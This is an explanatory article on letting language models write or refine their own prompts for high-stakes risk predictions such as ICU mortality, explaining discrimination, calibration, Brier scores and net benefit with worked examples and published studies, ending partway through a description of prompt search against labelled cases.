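# Letting language models write their own prompts for high-stakes predictions: effects on discrimination and calibration

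## Prompts written by the model, and how a risk prediction is scored

Meta-prompting is the practice of having a language model write or refine a prompt, the instructions that it or another model then follows. Many of its uses carry little risk, such as producing summaries, code or marketing copy. More is at stake when someone acts on a probability from the model, such as the chance that a patient dies, a defendant misses a court date, a borrower defaults or a child comes to harm. These predictions may rank people's risks in the wrong order, or rank them correctly but be too high or too low.

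Suppose a hospital wants a language model to estimate the probability that each patient entering intensive care will die before discharge. A doctor writes a short prompt that asks for this probability as a number between 0 and 1, given the patient's record, and the answers look plausible. A colleague suggests letting the model write the prompt, confident that it will be more thorough. The new prompt is a page long, with numbered steps, a list of warning signs and a format for the answer. The hospital now needs a way to tell whether this prompt produces better probabilities with the same patients and the same model.

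Both parts of this case have real counterparts. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models*, asked ChatGPT for the probability of in-hospital death for each of 435 intensive-care patients with bleeding in the brain, giving it 18 facts recorded at admission. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering in Clinical Practice*, a tutorial for clinicians, recommend meta-prompting to improve a prompt before using it. No published study seems to have measured both the ranking and the accuracy of the probabilities for a model-written prompt in medicine, justice, credit or child welfare. The available evidence is indirect and comes from forecasting questions, elaborate prompts that people wrote, and experiments on how much predictions change with the wording.

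### Several practices under one name

The term "metaprompt" predates ChatGPT. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (2021) used it for text that a model expands into a specific prompt when combined with a question. A phrase as short as "This problem asks us to" could work, because the model would continue it by stating the task and then a procedure. Later writers used the term more broadly. In *Meta Prompting for AI Systems*, Zhang, Yuan and Yao (2023) apply it to a reusable outline of solution steps without worked examples, which a person may well have written, and add a recursive version in which a model proposes edits to the prompt. Varughese's IBM explainer, *What is meta prompting?*, uses the term for human-written templates, prompts that a model writes for itself and systems of several models. For risk prediction, it matters what information the model is given when it writes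 the prompt.

The model writing the prompt may have only a task description. The Generate button in OpenAI's developer tools works this way, according to OpenAI's *Prompt generation* guide. The tool sends the user's description to a model together with standing instructions for writing prompts. Those instructions call for reasoning before conclusions, a detailed output format, and examples where they help. They contain nothing about probabilities or how common an outcome is. Anthropic's *prompting tools* include a similar generator, offered as a starting point for further testing. In the hospital's case, the model would write its page of instructions without seeing any patient data.

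A model can also criticise and rewrite a draft prompt without any outcome data. In Liu and colleagues' example, a clinician starts with a bare question about the symptoms and risk factors of pneumonia. The model's critique identifies that the question lacks the patient's age, other illnesses and any reference to guidelines, and the rewritten version adds them. *RASPRef* (2026) describes a similar automated method, which refines prompts using earlier reasoning traces and signals that the system derives itself, without human labels. Self-critique can catch omissions like these, but it cannot reveal that the predicted death rate is twice the true one, because the model has no data on which patients died.

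Refinement against labelled cases, which are past cases with known outcomes, supplies that missing information. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026), the researchers split 100, 200 or 300 examples equally into training and validation halves. They ran the current prompt on the training half, showed a model the examples that prompt got wrong, and asked for revised prompts. They then chose among the revisions by accuracy, the share of right answers, on the validation half. They repeated this for up to three rounds and kept a separate test set for the final score. A hospital that copied the procedure unchanged would be selecting for correct yes-or-no calls, and a prompt can improve accuracy while its probabilities get worse. OpenAI offered a similar commercial tool that worked from users' ratings and automatic graders, and scheduled the dataset-backed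 version to close on November 30, 2026. In its guide to the tool, *Prompt optimizer*, OpenAI warns that an optimized prompt can do worse than the original on specific inputs.

The name also covers a different method. *Meta-Prompting* (Suzgun and Kalai, 2024) sets up GPT-4 as a "conductor" that breaks a question into parts, writes instructions for fresh copies of itself, and merges their replies. Each copy sees only what the conductor passes on. When the conductor could also run Python code, this method beat a standard prompt by an average of 17.1% across tasks such as arithmetic puzzles, chess problems and sonnets. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to delegate to other models. A conductor writes new instructions for every question, so the hospital would have no single prompt to compare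 with the doctor's.

From here on, meta-prompting means writing a prompt from a task description, refining it by self-critique, or refining it against labelled cases. It excludes conductor systems. A *generated prompt* is a task prompt that a model wrote or rewrote in one of these ways. A *plain prompt*, the baseline, is a short human-written text that states the case, the outcome and the answer format. The format matters because a yes-or-no answer sorts patients into two groups but gives no probability to check. For example, *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* used a prompt that told GPT-4o to answer with exactly one word, yes or no, on whether a patient was at risk of dying in hospital.

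*On Meta-Prompting* (de Wynter, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, to argue that meta-prompting, in which a model generates the prompt, will always outperform traditional prompting. In its experiments, users rated the generated prompts and their outputs as more suitable than the baselines. Zhang and colleagues also use category theory but are much more cautious. They write that their construction keeps the record of edits consistent but does not guarantee that repeated refinement converges or raises accuracy. The cautious view is safer for risk prediction, because a user can judge whether a summary is suitable by reading it but needs a set of outcomes to check whether a forecast of 0.3 was right.

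### Ten patients, scored by hand

Suppose the doctor's plain prompt has produced forecasts for ten patients, and the hospital now knows that three of them died.

| Patient | Forecast | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | died | 0.16 |
| B | 0.3 | died | 0.49 |
| C | 0.2 | died | 0.64 |
| D | 0.4 | survived | 0.16 |
| E | 0.3 | survived | 0.09 |
| F | 0.2 | survived | 0.04 |
| G | 0.2 | survived | 0.04 |
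| H, I, J | 0.1 each | survived | 0.01 each |

*Discrimination* is how well the forecasts rank cases with the outcome above cases without it. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This equals the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is expected from random guessing.

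Pairing each of the three patients who died with each of the seven survivors gives 21 pairs. Patient A, at 0.6, ranks above all seven survivors and scores 7 points. Patient B, at 0.3, ranks above F, G, H, I and J and scores half a point for tying with E, but ranks below D, for a total of 5.5. Patient C, at 0.2, ranks above H, I and J and scores half a point each for tying with F and G, but ranks below D and E, for a total of 4. The three patients score 16.5 points together, and 16.5/21 = 0.786.

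*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The crudest check compares the average forecast with the *base rate*, the share of cases in the relevant population that have the outcome. The ten forecasts average 0.25, and the observed rate was 0.30. The forecasts add up to 2.5 expected deaths, and the actual number was three, which is as close to 2.5 as a whole number can be.

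An average can hide errors that cancel out, so *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) sets out stricter tests. The calibration slope measures the spread of the forecasts and should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. The calibration intercept should be 0. It is negative when forecasts are too high overall and positive when they are too low. A further test checks whether about 10 in 100 patients with a forecast of 10% have the event, and likewise at every other level. The calibration curve shows this by plotting observed rates against forecasts.

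Machine-learning papers often summarize that plot as one number, the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between the forecast and the observed rate across groups of cases with similar forecasts, weighted by group size. For the ten patients, grouped by identical forecasts, the error is 0.19. With so few patients, this high value means almost nothing. One of the three patients with a forecast of 0.2 died, so the observed rate in that group was 33%, but a single different outcome would have made it 0% or 67%. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without it for a precise calibration curve.

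The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for a death and 0 for survival. Lower scores are better. Patient B died after a forecast of 0.3, so the error is 0.7 and the squared error is 0.49. The ten squared errors add up to 1.65, so the score is 0.165. For comparison, giving every patient the base rate of 0.3 would score 0.21, so the plain prompt did better than a forecast that uses no information about individual patients.

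A *threshold* is the probability above which someone acts on a case. Suppose the hospital calls in a specialist team for anyone above 0.25. It calls the team for A, B, D and E, who include two of the three patients who died (a sensitivity of 2/3), and correctly doesn't call it for five of the seven survivors (a specificity of 5/7). Choosing 0.25 means the hospital regards visits to patients whose true risk is exactly 25% as breaking even. The team makes three needless visits for every needed one among these patients, so the hospital is treating the harm of a needless visit as a third of the benefit of a needed one. *Net benefit* is the number of needed visits minus a third of the needless ones, divided by the number of patients, which here is (2 − 2/3)/10 = 0.133.

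### Good ranking with bad numbers, and the reverse

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Halving every forecast in the table leaves all 21 comparisons unchanged, although the probabilities are then far too low. Giving all ten patients a forecast of 0.3 makes the average forecast match the death rate exactly but removes the ranking.

| Forecasts | AUROC | Average forecast | Brier score | Patients above 0.25 | Deaths among them | Net benefit |
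|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.786 | 0.25 | 0.165 | 4 | 2 | 0.133 |
| The same, halved | 0.786 | 0.125 | 0.211 | 1 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 for everyone | 0.500 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 10 | 3 | 0.067 |

The halved forecasts and the flat ones have nearly the same Brier score, because the score combines poor calibration and poor discrimination into one number. A hospital that looked only at the Brier score would miss the practical difference. Someone who knows that the forecasts are half of what they should be can correct them by doubling them, but no calculation can recover a ranking from ten identical forecasts.

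Real models can also have similar discrimination but different calibration. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two British tools for predicting heart disease and stroke over ten years, QRISK2 and a version of the Framingham score, in 2 million patients. Their AUROCs were nearly equal, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for Framingham, but Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, almost twice as many as the 110 selected by QRISK2.

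Saito, Nihei and colleagues (2025), in *External validation and comparison of clinical prediction models*, report the opposite case, in which the probabilities improved but the ranking of patients did not change. They took an American score for predicting kidney injury after the cancer drug cisplatin and applied it to 1,684 patients in a Japanese hospital. Its AUROC was a modest 0.613, its probabilities were too high on average, and acting on them above a threshold of about 12.5% would have done net harm. The team then recalibrated the score, which means adjusting its probabilities with a function fitted on labelled cases. The AUROC stayed at 0.613, the Brier score fell from 0.102 to 0.096, and the net benefit became positive over a wide range of thresholds. They fitted and scored the adjustment on the same patients, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. This does not explain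 the unchanged AUROC, because stretching or shifting all the scores together does not change their order.

A Brier score can be small simply because the outcome is rare. In the same data, only 2.1% of patients developed severe kidney injury, and the recalibrated score had a Brier score of 0.021 for that outcome. Predicting a 2.1% risk for every patient would also have given a Brier score of 0.021.

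Still, researchers often check only the ranking. According to the cardiac-surgery review *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, calibration is the performance measure that appraisals of machine-learning predictions most often find missing. Kuo and colleagues reported AUROCs for their ChatGPT forecasts but ran no formal calibration analysis, so they treated the outputs as relative scores.

### What each error costs

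How much harm a ranking or calibration error does depends on how the forecast is used to make a decision. If a ward gives its four free beds to the four patients at highest risk, halving every forecast does no harm, because the same four patients get the beds. A ranking error does harm because it gives a bed to a patient who would have recovered anyway instead of a dying patient who needed it. If the ward instead admits everyone with a forecast above 25%, halving the forecasts would exclude patient B, who died, even though beds were free.

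Bail decisions resemble the second rule more than the first, since a judge has no fixed number of releases to grant. If a court releases anyone whose chance of missing a hearing is below 20%, forecasts that are too high will lead it to jail people who would have turned up, however well the model ranks defendants. Forecasts that are too low will lead it to release people it should have held under its own rule. If the model ranks defendants poorly, the court makes both mistakes at once, and the failure is harder to notice because the total number of people in jail may look normal.

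Lenders use the predicted probability of default to set prices. On a one-year loan of $10,000 with a predicted 5% chance of total loss, the expected loss is $500. If the true chance is 10%, the expected loss is $1,000, and the lender will be short by $500 on average for every such loan. If the prediction is too high, the lender overcharges or turns away people who would have repaid. Poor ranking leads the lender to reject good borrowers and approve bad ones, even when the average default forecast is correct.

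All of these measures treat the recorded outcome as the truth, but in high-stakes settings earlier decisions partly determine what gets recorded. A defendant held in jail cannot miss a hearing, so the file shows no failure to appear, whatever the person would have done if released. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this decision dependency and study it in child welfare, health care and employment. A worker screening calls about children wants to know the risk to a child if the agency does nothing. But the records also include children who received an investigation and services, some of whom did well because of that help. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], the expected outcome without intervention for a child with features X, while the records give E[Y | X], the expected outcome under the agency's past decisions. A model can match E[Y | X] perfectly and look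 well calibrated in every test above, yet mark children as low-risk when it was the agency's help that had kept them safe.

The standard remedy is to fit the model only on cases that received no intervention, which works if the recorded features capture everything that affected both the earlier decisions and the outcomes, and if some similar children received no intervention. Zhang and Coston tested whether language models would apply this remedy by asking 11 of them to write code for a predictor, with varying amounts of guidance. Without a hint, the six earlier models never handled the problem in child welfare or health care, and the five newer ones did so in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. In more than half of the newer models' child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the problem but the code did not address it. When the prompt specified the target,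 the necessary assumption and the procedure, the success rate rose to between 99% and 100%. Writing code for a predictor differs from writing a prompt for one, but both start with choosing what to predict. A hospital or agency that lets the model write the prompt would do better to make that choice itself and state it in the task description.

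## What a plain prompt achieves before any refinement

Before having a language model generate a prompt, the hospital needs to score the doctor's plain prompt on past patients with known outcomes. Without that score, it can't tell whether the generated prompt is better. An AUROC of 0.80 from the generated prompt is an improvement if the plain prompt reached 0.75, but a decline if it reached 0.87.

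The hospital also needs to score a conventional statistical model on the same patients, to find out how well the records can predict outcomes. Death, default and missed court dates depend partly on things that no file contains, so no method ranks people perfectly, and the best achievable score differs from task to task. Suppose the plain prompt reaches an AUROC of 0.75. If a model fitted to the hospital's own past cases reaches only 0.76, a better prompt will probably add little. If the fitted model reaches 0.90, the records contain information that the language model isn't using, and the hospital may do better to use the fitted model instead. Both need to be scored on the same patients because AUROC depends on who is in the sample. A ward that mixes mild and severe cases is easier to rank than one where everyone is gravely ill.

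### Four prompts for patients with brain haemorrhage

Kuo and colleagues made this comparison using the records of 1,451 adults admitted to intensive care at three hospitals between 2016 and 2021. Their conventional model was XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. They trained it on 1,016 of the patients, then tested both XGBoost and ChatGPT on the other 435, of whom 86 died. Both models received the same 18 facts about each patient, including pupil reactions, coma scores and the use of drugs to raise blood pressure.

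People wrote all four ChatGPT prompts. The zero-shot prompt, which contained no example patients, comes closest to a plain prompt. The few-shot prompt added past patients with known outcomes, the chain-of-thought prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the fourth did both. The table gives the share of deaths (sensitivity) and of survivors (specificity) correctly predicted at a threshold of 0.5. The best threshold maximizes the sum of sensitivity and specificity.

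| Method | AUROC (95% interval) | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.913 (0.882–0.944) | 0.581 | 0.951 | 0.16 |
| Zero-shot | 0.874 (0.837–0.911) | 0.965 | 0.560 | 0.86 |
| Few-shot | 0.861 (0.820–0.901) | 0.988 | 0.380 | 0.86 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.868 (0.830–0.906) | 0.895 | 0.649 | 0.88 |
| Few-shot and chain-of-thought | 0.864 (0.823–0.904) | 0.895 | 0.671 | 0.74 |

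XGBoost ranked the patients best, by a statistically significant margin. The zero-shot prompt scored 0.006 to 0.013 higher than the three longer prompts, but the researchers did not test the prompts against one another, and the intervals overlap almost entirely. The longer prompts may not have made the ranking worse, but they did not visibly improve it.

The prompts differed much more at a fixed threshold of 0.5. The zero-shot prompt flagged 83 of the 86 patients who died and about 154 of the 349 survivors. The few-shot prompt flagged two more of the patients who died and about 60 more survivors. These differences almost vanished when each prompt had its own best threshold. All four prompts then correctly classified about 75% of the patients who died and about 75% of the survivors, compared with 83% of each group for XGBoost.

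Kuo and colleagues warn that a high best threshold is not direct evidence of poor calibration, but their published figures can be used to calculate a minimum for the average forecast. With the zero-shot prompt, about 149 patients had forecasts of at least 0.86, and about 88 more had forecasts between 0.5 and 0.86. Even if everyone else had a forecast of zero, the average would be (149 × 0.86 + 88 × 0.5)/435, or about 0.40, compared with a death rate of 0.20. The same calculation gives a minimum of 0.47 for the few-shot prompt, 0.36 for chain-of-thought and 0.30 for the combination, so forecasts from all four prompts were too high on average. The wording may have contributed, because the instructions were to give a "relative" likelihood of death, which is not quite a frequency. The few-shot examples may have contributed too, because they were all patients who had died.

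The researchers also asked ChatGPT to rank the 18 facts by importance, and it consistently ranked the motor part of the coma score high, although XGBoost made little use of it. They suggest that ChatGPT relied on general medical plausibility, while XGBoost relied on patterns in these patients. The evidence for this is thin because the motor score overlaps with other parts of the coma score that XGBoost did use.

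The team tested one chat model, GPT-5.3 Instant, in March 2026 through a web page that does not show the exact version. They submitted each prompt once, with all 435 patients in a single file. A forecast could therefore depend on the other patients in the file, and nobody knows how much it would change on a second run. A doctor who asks about one patient at a time may get different numbers. XGBoost also had an advantage because it was trained on patients from the same three hospitals. No model wrote any of the prompts, so the study provides a baseline for meta-prompting but does not test it.

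### Other models, and hospitals with little data

Older language models did far worse. Brown, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models are less effective at clinical prediction tasks*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 1,500 patients for each of two tasks. Boosted trees reached an AUROC of 0.847 for discharge within 24 hours and 0.894 for transfer from the emergency department to intensive care. GPT-4 reached 0.629 and 0.602, and GPT-3.5 was barely better than chance, at 0.537 and 0.517. But on the transfer task, GPT-3.5 had a much better Brier score than GPT-4, 0.06 against 0.219. Transfers were probably rare, which makes a low Brier score easy to get.

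Newer language models have narrowed the gap with conventional models on some tasks but not others. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.1 without any training examples on two public intensive-care datasets. For death in hospital, it reached an AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.878 for the best conventional model. For sepsis within the next six hours, it reached 0.722, compared with 0.897. Testing the model only on deaths would not have revealed how badly it ranked patients for sepsis.

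The argument for using a language model is stronger when few labelled cases are available to train a conventional model. *ClinicRealm* (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on structured hospital records of measurements such as blood pressure and laboratory values. In predicting death in hospital, the best conventional model reached an AUROC of 0.943 with the full training data, but none exceeded 0.800 with ten training cases. GPT-5 reached 0.813 with no training on the task. GPT-4o reached 0.860, but only with an elaborate prompt that included examples.

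These comparisons are less reliable than they look. The test set had 200 patients, fewer than 20 of whom died, so by the usual formula an AUROC of 0.86 has a margin of error of about ±0.1. The records also covered the whole hospital stay, which makes prediction easier than it would be at admission.

Language models did better with clinical notes. Using notes from the first 24 hours, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.908 and GPT-5 scored 0.898, compared with 0.880 for GatorTron, a smaller medical language model that the researchers trained on the task. These were real forecasts because the notes were written before the outcome. Scores were higher with discharge summaries, at 0.976 for GPT-5, but staff write those when the outcome is already known. Adding the structured records to the summaries lowered GPT-5's score to 0.920, so more information does not always improve how well a model ranks patients.

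A clinic facing a new disease, with only a few dozen past patients, has the most reason to try a plain prompt but is least able to check the predicted probabilities, because a precise calibration curve needs hundreds of cases.

### Useful ranking with unreliable probabilities

The first broad study of language models as risk scores, *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024), found that they ranked people well but were poorly calibrated. It gave 17 models ten facts about each of 160,000 people in US census data and asked, as a multiple-choice question, whether the person earned more than $50,000. The score came from the probabilities of the answer letters. Most of the larger models reached AUROCs between 0.83 and 0.86, better than logistic regression (0.79) but worse than XGBoost (0.90), both of which were trained on 1.5 million other people.

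The language models were poorly calibrated. Their expected calibration error ranged from 0.14 to 0.63, compared with 0.03 for logistic regression and almost zero for XGBoost. Base models, which have only learned to continue text, gave scores close to 0.5. Models further trained to follow instructions often gave scores near 0 or 1, even when the facts left a person's income uncertain.

More recent models show the same split. In *SDS screen-positive prediction from structured questionnaires in university students*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) predicted whether each of 2,186 Chinese students would score above a cut-off on a depression questionnaire, using their age, sex and answers to other questionnaires. About 24% scored above it. They tested several prompts, the simplest of which stated the task and the answer format.

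| Method | AUROC | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, simplest prompt | 0.798 | 0.168 | 0.134 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, simplest prompt | 0.624 | 0.173 | 0.061 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview, simplest prompt | 0.814 | 0.294 | 0.361 |
| Logistic regression | 0.844 | 0.174 | 0.204 |
| XGBoost | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.045 |

Gemini ranked the students best of the three language models, as measured by AUROC, but its probabilities were so far off that predicting the base rate for every student would have produced a better Brier score, about 0.184. Claude had the smallest calibration error but by far the weakest ranking. The choice between the two models therefore depends on whether one selects by AUROC alone or by calibration error alone.

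Logistic regression ranked students almost as well as XGBoost but had a larger calibration error than GPT or Claude, probably because the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer, positive cases in training, which pushes probabilities up. They also recalibrated XGBoost on 391 other students but did not recalibrate the language models, so part of XGBoost's lead in calibration comes from recalibration. The outcome was a questionnaire score from the same survey, and predicting a later diagnosis would probably be harder.

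*Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (Ren, Cortes-Gomez et al., 2025) examined whether users can tell in advance, without any known outcomes, if a model will do well on their task. It tested four models with one fixed style of prompt on 316 tasks from 31 datasets. AUROCs ranged from below 0.5 to above 0.9. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of this variation, and differences between tasks on the same dataset accounted for the rest. Success at predicting one outcome from a set of records is therefore weak evidence that the model will predict another outcome well from the same records.

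The spread of a model's forecasts was the best indicator of how well it ranked people. A model that gave nearly everyone the same score usually ranked them poorly. For GPT-4o mini, the average AUROC was 0.84 on tasks where the scores had a standard deviation of at least 0.4, compared with 0.72 overall. Asking a model beforehand how well it would do was less informative, and for the smaller models it was useless.

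However, a wide spread is not evidence of calibration. The standard deviation of a set of probabilities is at most 0.5, and reaches that only when half are 0 and half are 1. Scores with a standard deviation of 0.4 are therefore mostly close to 0 or 1, as overconfident forecasts are. In many of the tasks, Ren and colleagues found forecasts that were consistently too high or too low, sometimes even when they ranked cases well. Recalibration can often correct this error, but it requires labelled cases. Ren and colleagues recommend using the spread to screen out unpromising tasks, and still testing on known outcomes before any consequential use.

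### Getting a probability out of the model

The doctor's prompt uses the simplest way to get a probability from a language model, which is to ask for a number. But models' answers cluster on a few round values. Jang and colleagues asked the open model gpt-oss-120b, with its reasoning mode turned off, for the risk of death for 3,228 intensive-care patients. A single value accounted for 37% of the answers, and seven values accounted for 75%. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a medical model gave the same confidence for 96% of the tissue images it classified.

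Such ties limit how well the forecasts can rank patients. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* points out that a score that is nearly always the same cannot rank cases. In the ten-patient example, three of the 21 pairs were ties, and the AUROC was 0.786. Finer forecasts would have raised it to 0.857 if they broke all three ties correctly, or lowered it to 0.714 if they broke all three wrongly. Thresholds also cannot separate tied patients, so if 37% of patients share one forecast, moving the threshold past that value reclassifies all of them at once.

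The second method calculates risk from the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Suppose the prompt asks whether the patient will die, and the model assigns a probability of 0.24 to "yes" and 0.56 to "no", with the rest spread over other tokens. The risk score is then 0.24/(0.24 + 0.56) = 0.30. This method produces far fewer tied scores than asking the model to state a number. For the same 3,228 patients, gpt-oss-120b gave 1,375 distinct token scores but only 55 distinct stated numbers. The method requires access to token probabilities, which the ChatGPT web page does not show.

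Finer-grained scores are not necessarily better calibrated. Gao, Myers and colleagues warn in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* (2025) that the probability of the next word is not the probability of a disease. When Cruz and colleagues had GPT-4o mini state a number instead of choosing an answer letter, its calibration error fell from 0.24 to 0.05, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.85 to 0.83. Most of the instruction-trained models changed in the same direction.

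Token scores also become little more than a yes or no when the model reasons before it answers. When gpt-oss-120b reasoned first in Jang and colleagues' test, it assigned a probability of at least 0.9998 to its chosen answer for every patient. About 72% of its written explanations ended with a verdict, such as that the patient was likely to die, which largely determined the answer that followed.

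The third method is to ask the model several times. One version uses the share of runs that answer "yes" as the score. Ten runs allow only 11 different scores, which brings back ties, and Jang and colleagues found that this share outperformed a single stated number only at about 30 runs per patient. The other version averages the stated numbers. Suppose two runs give 0.2 and 0.4 for a patient who dies. Their squared errors are 0.64 and 0.36, an average of 0.50, while the averaged forecast of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49. The improvement always equals the variance of the runs, here 0.01, so the averaged forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average score of the individual runs. Averaging reduces random variation but not errors that all the runs share, such as doubling the risk.

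Repeated runs are still useful because they show how stable the forecasts are. Yang and colleagues ran a prompt with two examples ten times for each of 2,258 students. With GPT-5.4 mini, 23.6% of the students received forecasts on both sides of the 0.5 threshold. With Gemini and a four-example prompt, 1.5% of students had inconsistent results. Setting the temperature (which controls the randomness of the output) to zero did not clearly help GPT, and a majority vote over ten runs barely improved its decisions.

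Researchers disagree about the best way to get a confidence estimate from a model. On medical exam questions, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC 0.71 to 0.87) than stated confidence did (0.51 to 0.70). But confidence in an exam answer is different from a patient's risk of dying. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reviews studies that reached opposite conclusions and shows that which method appears better can depend on how researchers measure it, even when the answers are identical.

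The hospital therefore has to use its own labelled cases to choose one method, and keep that method fixed when it compares prompts. A generated prompt that asks for two decimal places might raise the AUROC merely by breaking ties. A prompt that asks for reasoning first, as the instructions behind OpenAI's generator recommend, could push token scores to the extremes even if the patient data stay the same.

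## How a model is made to write or refine a prompt

The hospital has scored the doctor's prompt and chosen how to read a probability from the model. It can now ask a model for a replacement in a single request, have a model revise the prompt repeatedly without using patient outcomes, or search for a better prompt using past patients whose outcomes it knows. Developers tested these procedures on mathematics, question answering, text classification and writing. None of the experiments below involved forecasting a death, a default or harm to a child.

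### One-pass writing

The input is a task description or an existing prompt, and the output is one new prompt. With OpenAI's Generate button, the steps are:

1. The user types a description, such as "estimate the chance that an intensive-care patient dies before discharge".
2. The tool sends the description and its standing instructions, called a *meta-prompt*, to a model. The sample code from OpenAI uses GPT-5.6.
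3. The model returns a complete prompt. It opens with a short statement of the task and may continue with numbered steps, an output format, examples and notes on unusual cases.
4. The procedure stops there, because it consists of one request.

Anthropic's prompt improver starts from an existing prompt. According to Anthropic, it extracts any examples, drafts a structured template, adds detailed reasoning instructions and rewrites the examples to match. Users can also supply complaints about the current answers and samples of ideal ones. The Decoder reported at launch, in *Anthropic adds Claude-powered prompt optimizer to its AI development console*, that the tool did no automated testing against benchmarks.

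The table shows what one-pass writing might do to the doctor's prompt. Both prompts are invented illustrations.

| Plain prompt (invented) | Generated prompt (invented) | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| | You are a senior intensive-care physician with 20 years of experience in predicting patient outcomes. | Expert role |
| Here is the record of a patient on admission to intensive care. | Here is the record of a patient on admission to intensive care. | |
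| Estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. | Estimate the probability that the patient will die before leaving hospital. | |
| | Before answering, assess in turn: consciousness, breathing support, blood pressure, kidney function, age and chronic illness. | Checklist |
| | Assign a risk tier: low (below 0.10), moderate (0.10 to 0.30), high (0.30 to 0.60) or critical (above 0.60). | Risk tiers |
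| | Missing a deteriorating patient can cost a life. If in doubt, choose the higher tier. | Safety warning |
| Answer with a single number between 0 and 1. | Return JSON with the fields "reasoning", "tier" and "probability", in that order. Give the probability to two decimal places. | Output rules |

Most of these additions have counterparts in real products. Anthropic's published example starts with a short request to match a sentence to a Wikipedia article. The improved version calls the model "an intelligent text classification system" and gives it four steps to follow. It also includes two instructions that conflict if taken literally, one to write an analysis and the next to give the title "without any additional text". The output rules in the table follow OpenAI's meta-prompt, which recommends JSON (a structured format that software can read) for well-defined answers and always puts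 the conclusion last. The risk tiers imitate the bands common in clinical risk scores.

The checklist covers factors that the model probably already associates with death, the tier boundaries are round numbers, and the prompt omits the ward's death rate. The tiers and the warning could still change the forecasts by indicating which numbers to consider and whether to err high or low.

### Refinement without labels

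A model can also test and revise its own drafts in a loop. *Prompt Optimization with Minimal Unlabeled Input via Meta-Reasoning* (Sun and Wu, 2026) describes one such system, MR.PEA. The system takes a task description, one example question without an answer, and the required answer format, and returns the prompt that wins a series of comparisons.

1. The program joins the task description and the answer format to make a starting prompt.
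2. The model writes strategies for solving the task and criteria for judging answers. It may search the web, at most twice in the whole run.
3. The model invents a test question with a reference answer, varying the difficulty and setting from round to round.
4. The model rewrites the prompt using the strategies, the feedback from the previous round and the highest-ranked earlier prompts.
5. The model answers the invented question with the best prompt so far and with the new one. It compares the answers using its criteria, picks a winner and writes feedback.
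6. The program updates the ranking and returns to step 2. It stops after ten rounds, or sooner if the same prompt wins a set number of comparisons in a row.

Sun and Wu tested the method with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 87.2% with a direct question to 92.3%. On 22 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, it rose from 58.9% to 79.1%, compared with 73.7% for the best other method. Each run cost about one cent and took two minutes. An answer counted as correct only if the model put it inside the required tags, so better formatting may account for part of the gain.

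The invented questions helped most on varied tasks. Without them, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 70.8% at judging whether sentences about sports were plausible, but only from 98.8% to 97.6% on simple true-or-false logic. The refined sports prompt includes instructions to check each sentence against official records and cite dates and athletes, which a model without a search tool can do only from memory. A mortality prompt refined in the same way might require a comparison with published death rates, which the model might misremember.

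For the hospital, the test question would be an imaginary patient and the reference answer would be the model's own estimate, which would probably share any error in its forecasts. The comparison would then favour the forecast with the more convincing explanation. Sun and Wu warn that biases can go undetected without correct answers to check against, and they urge careful evaluation in safety-critical settings.

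### Search against labelled cases

Known outcomes give the loop something external to check against. The inputs are a starting prompt, labelled cases, a scoring rule and a budget. The output is the prompt with the best score on cases reserved for choosing between candidates. Programs differ in detail, but a typical search has these steps:

1. Divide the labelled cases into training, validation and test sets.
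2. Propose a prompt, or start with the existing one.
3. Run it on training cases and score the answers.
4. Show a model the errors and ask for a diagnosis.
5. Ask for a rewritten prompt that addresses the diagnosis.
6. Score the new prompt on the validation set and keep it if it does better.
7. Repeat from step 3 until the budget runs out or the score stops improving, then score the best prompt once on the test set.

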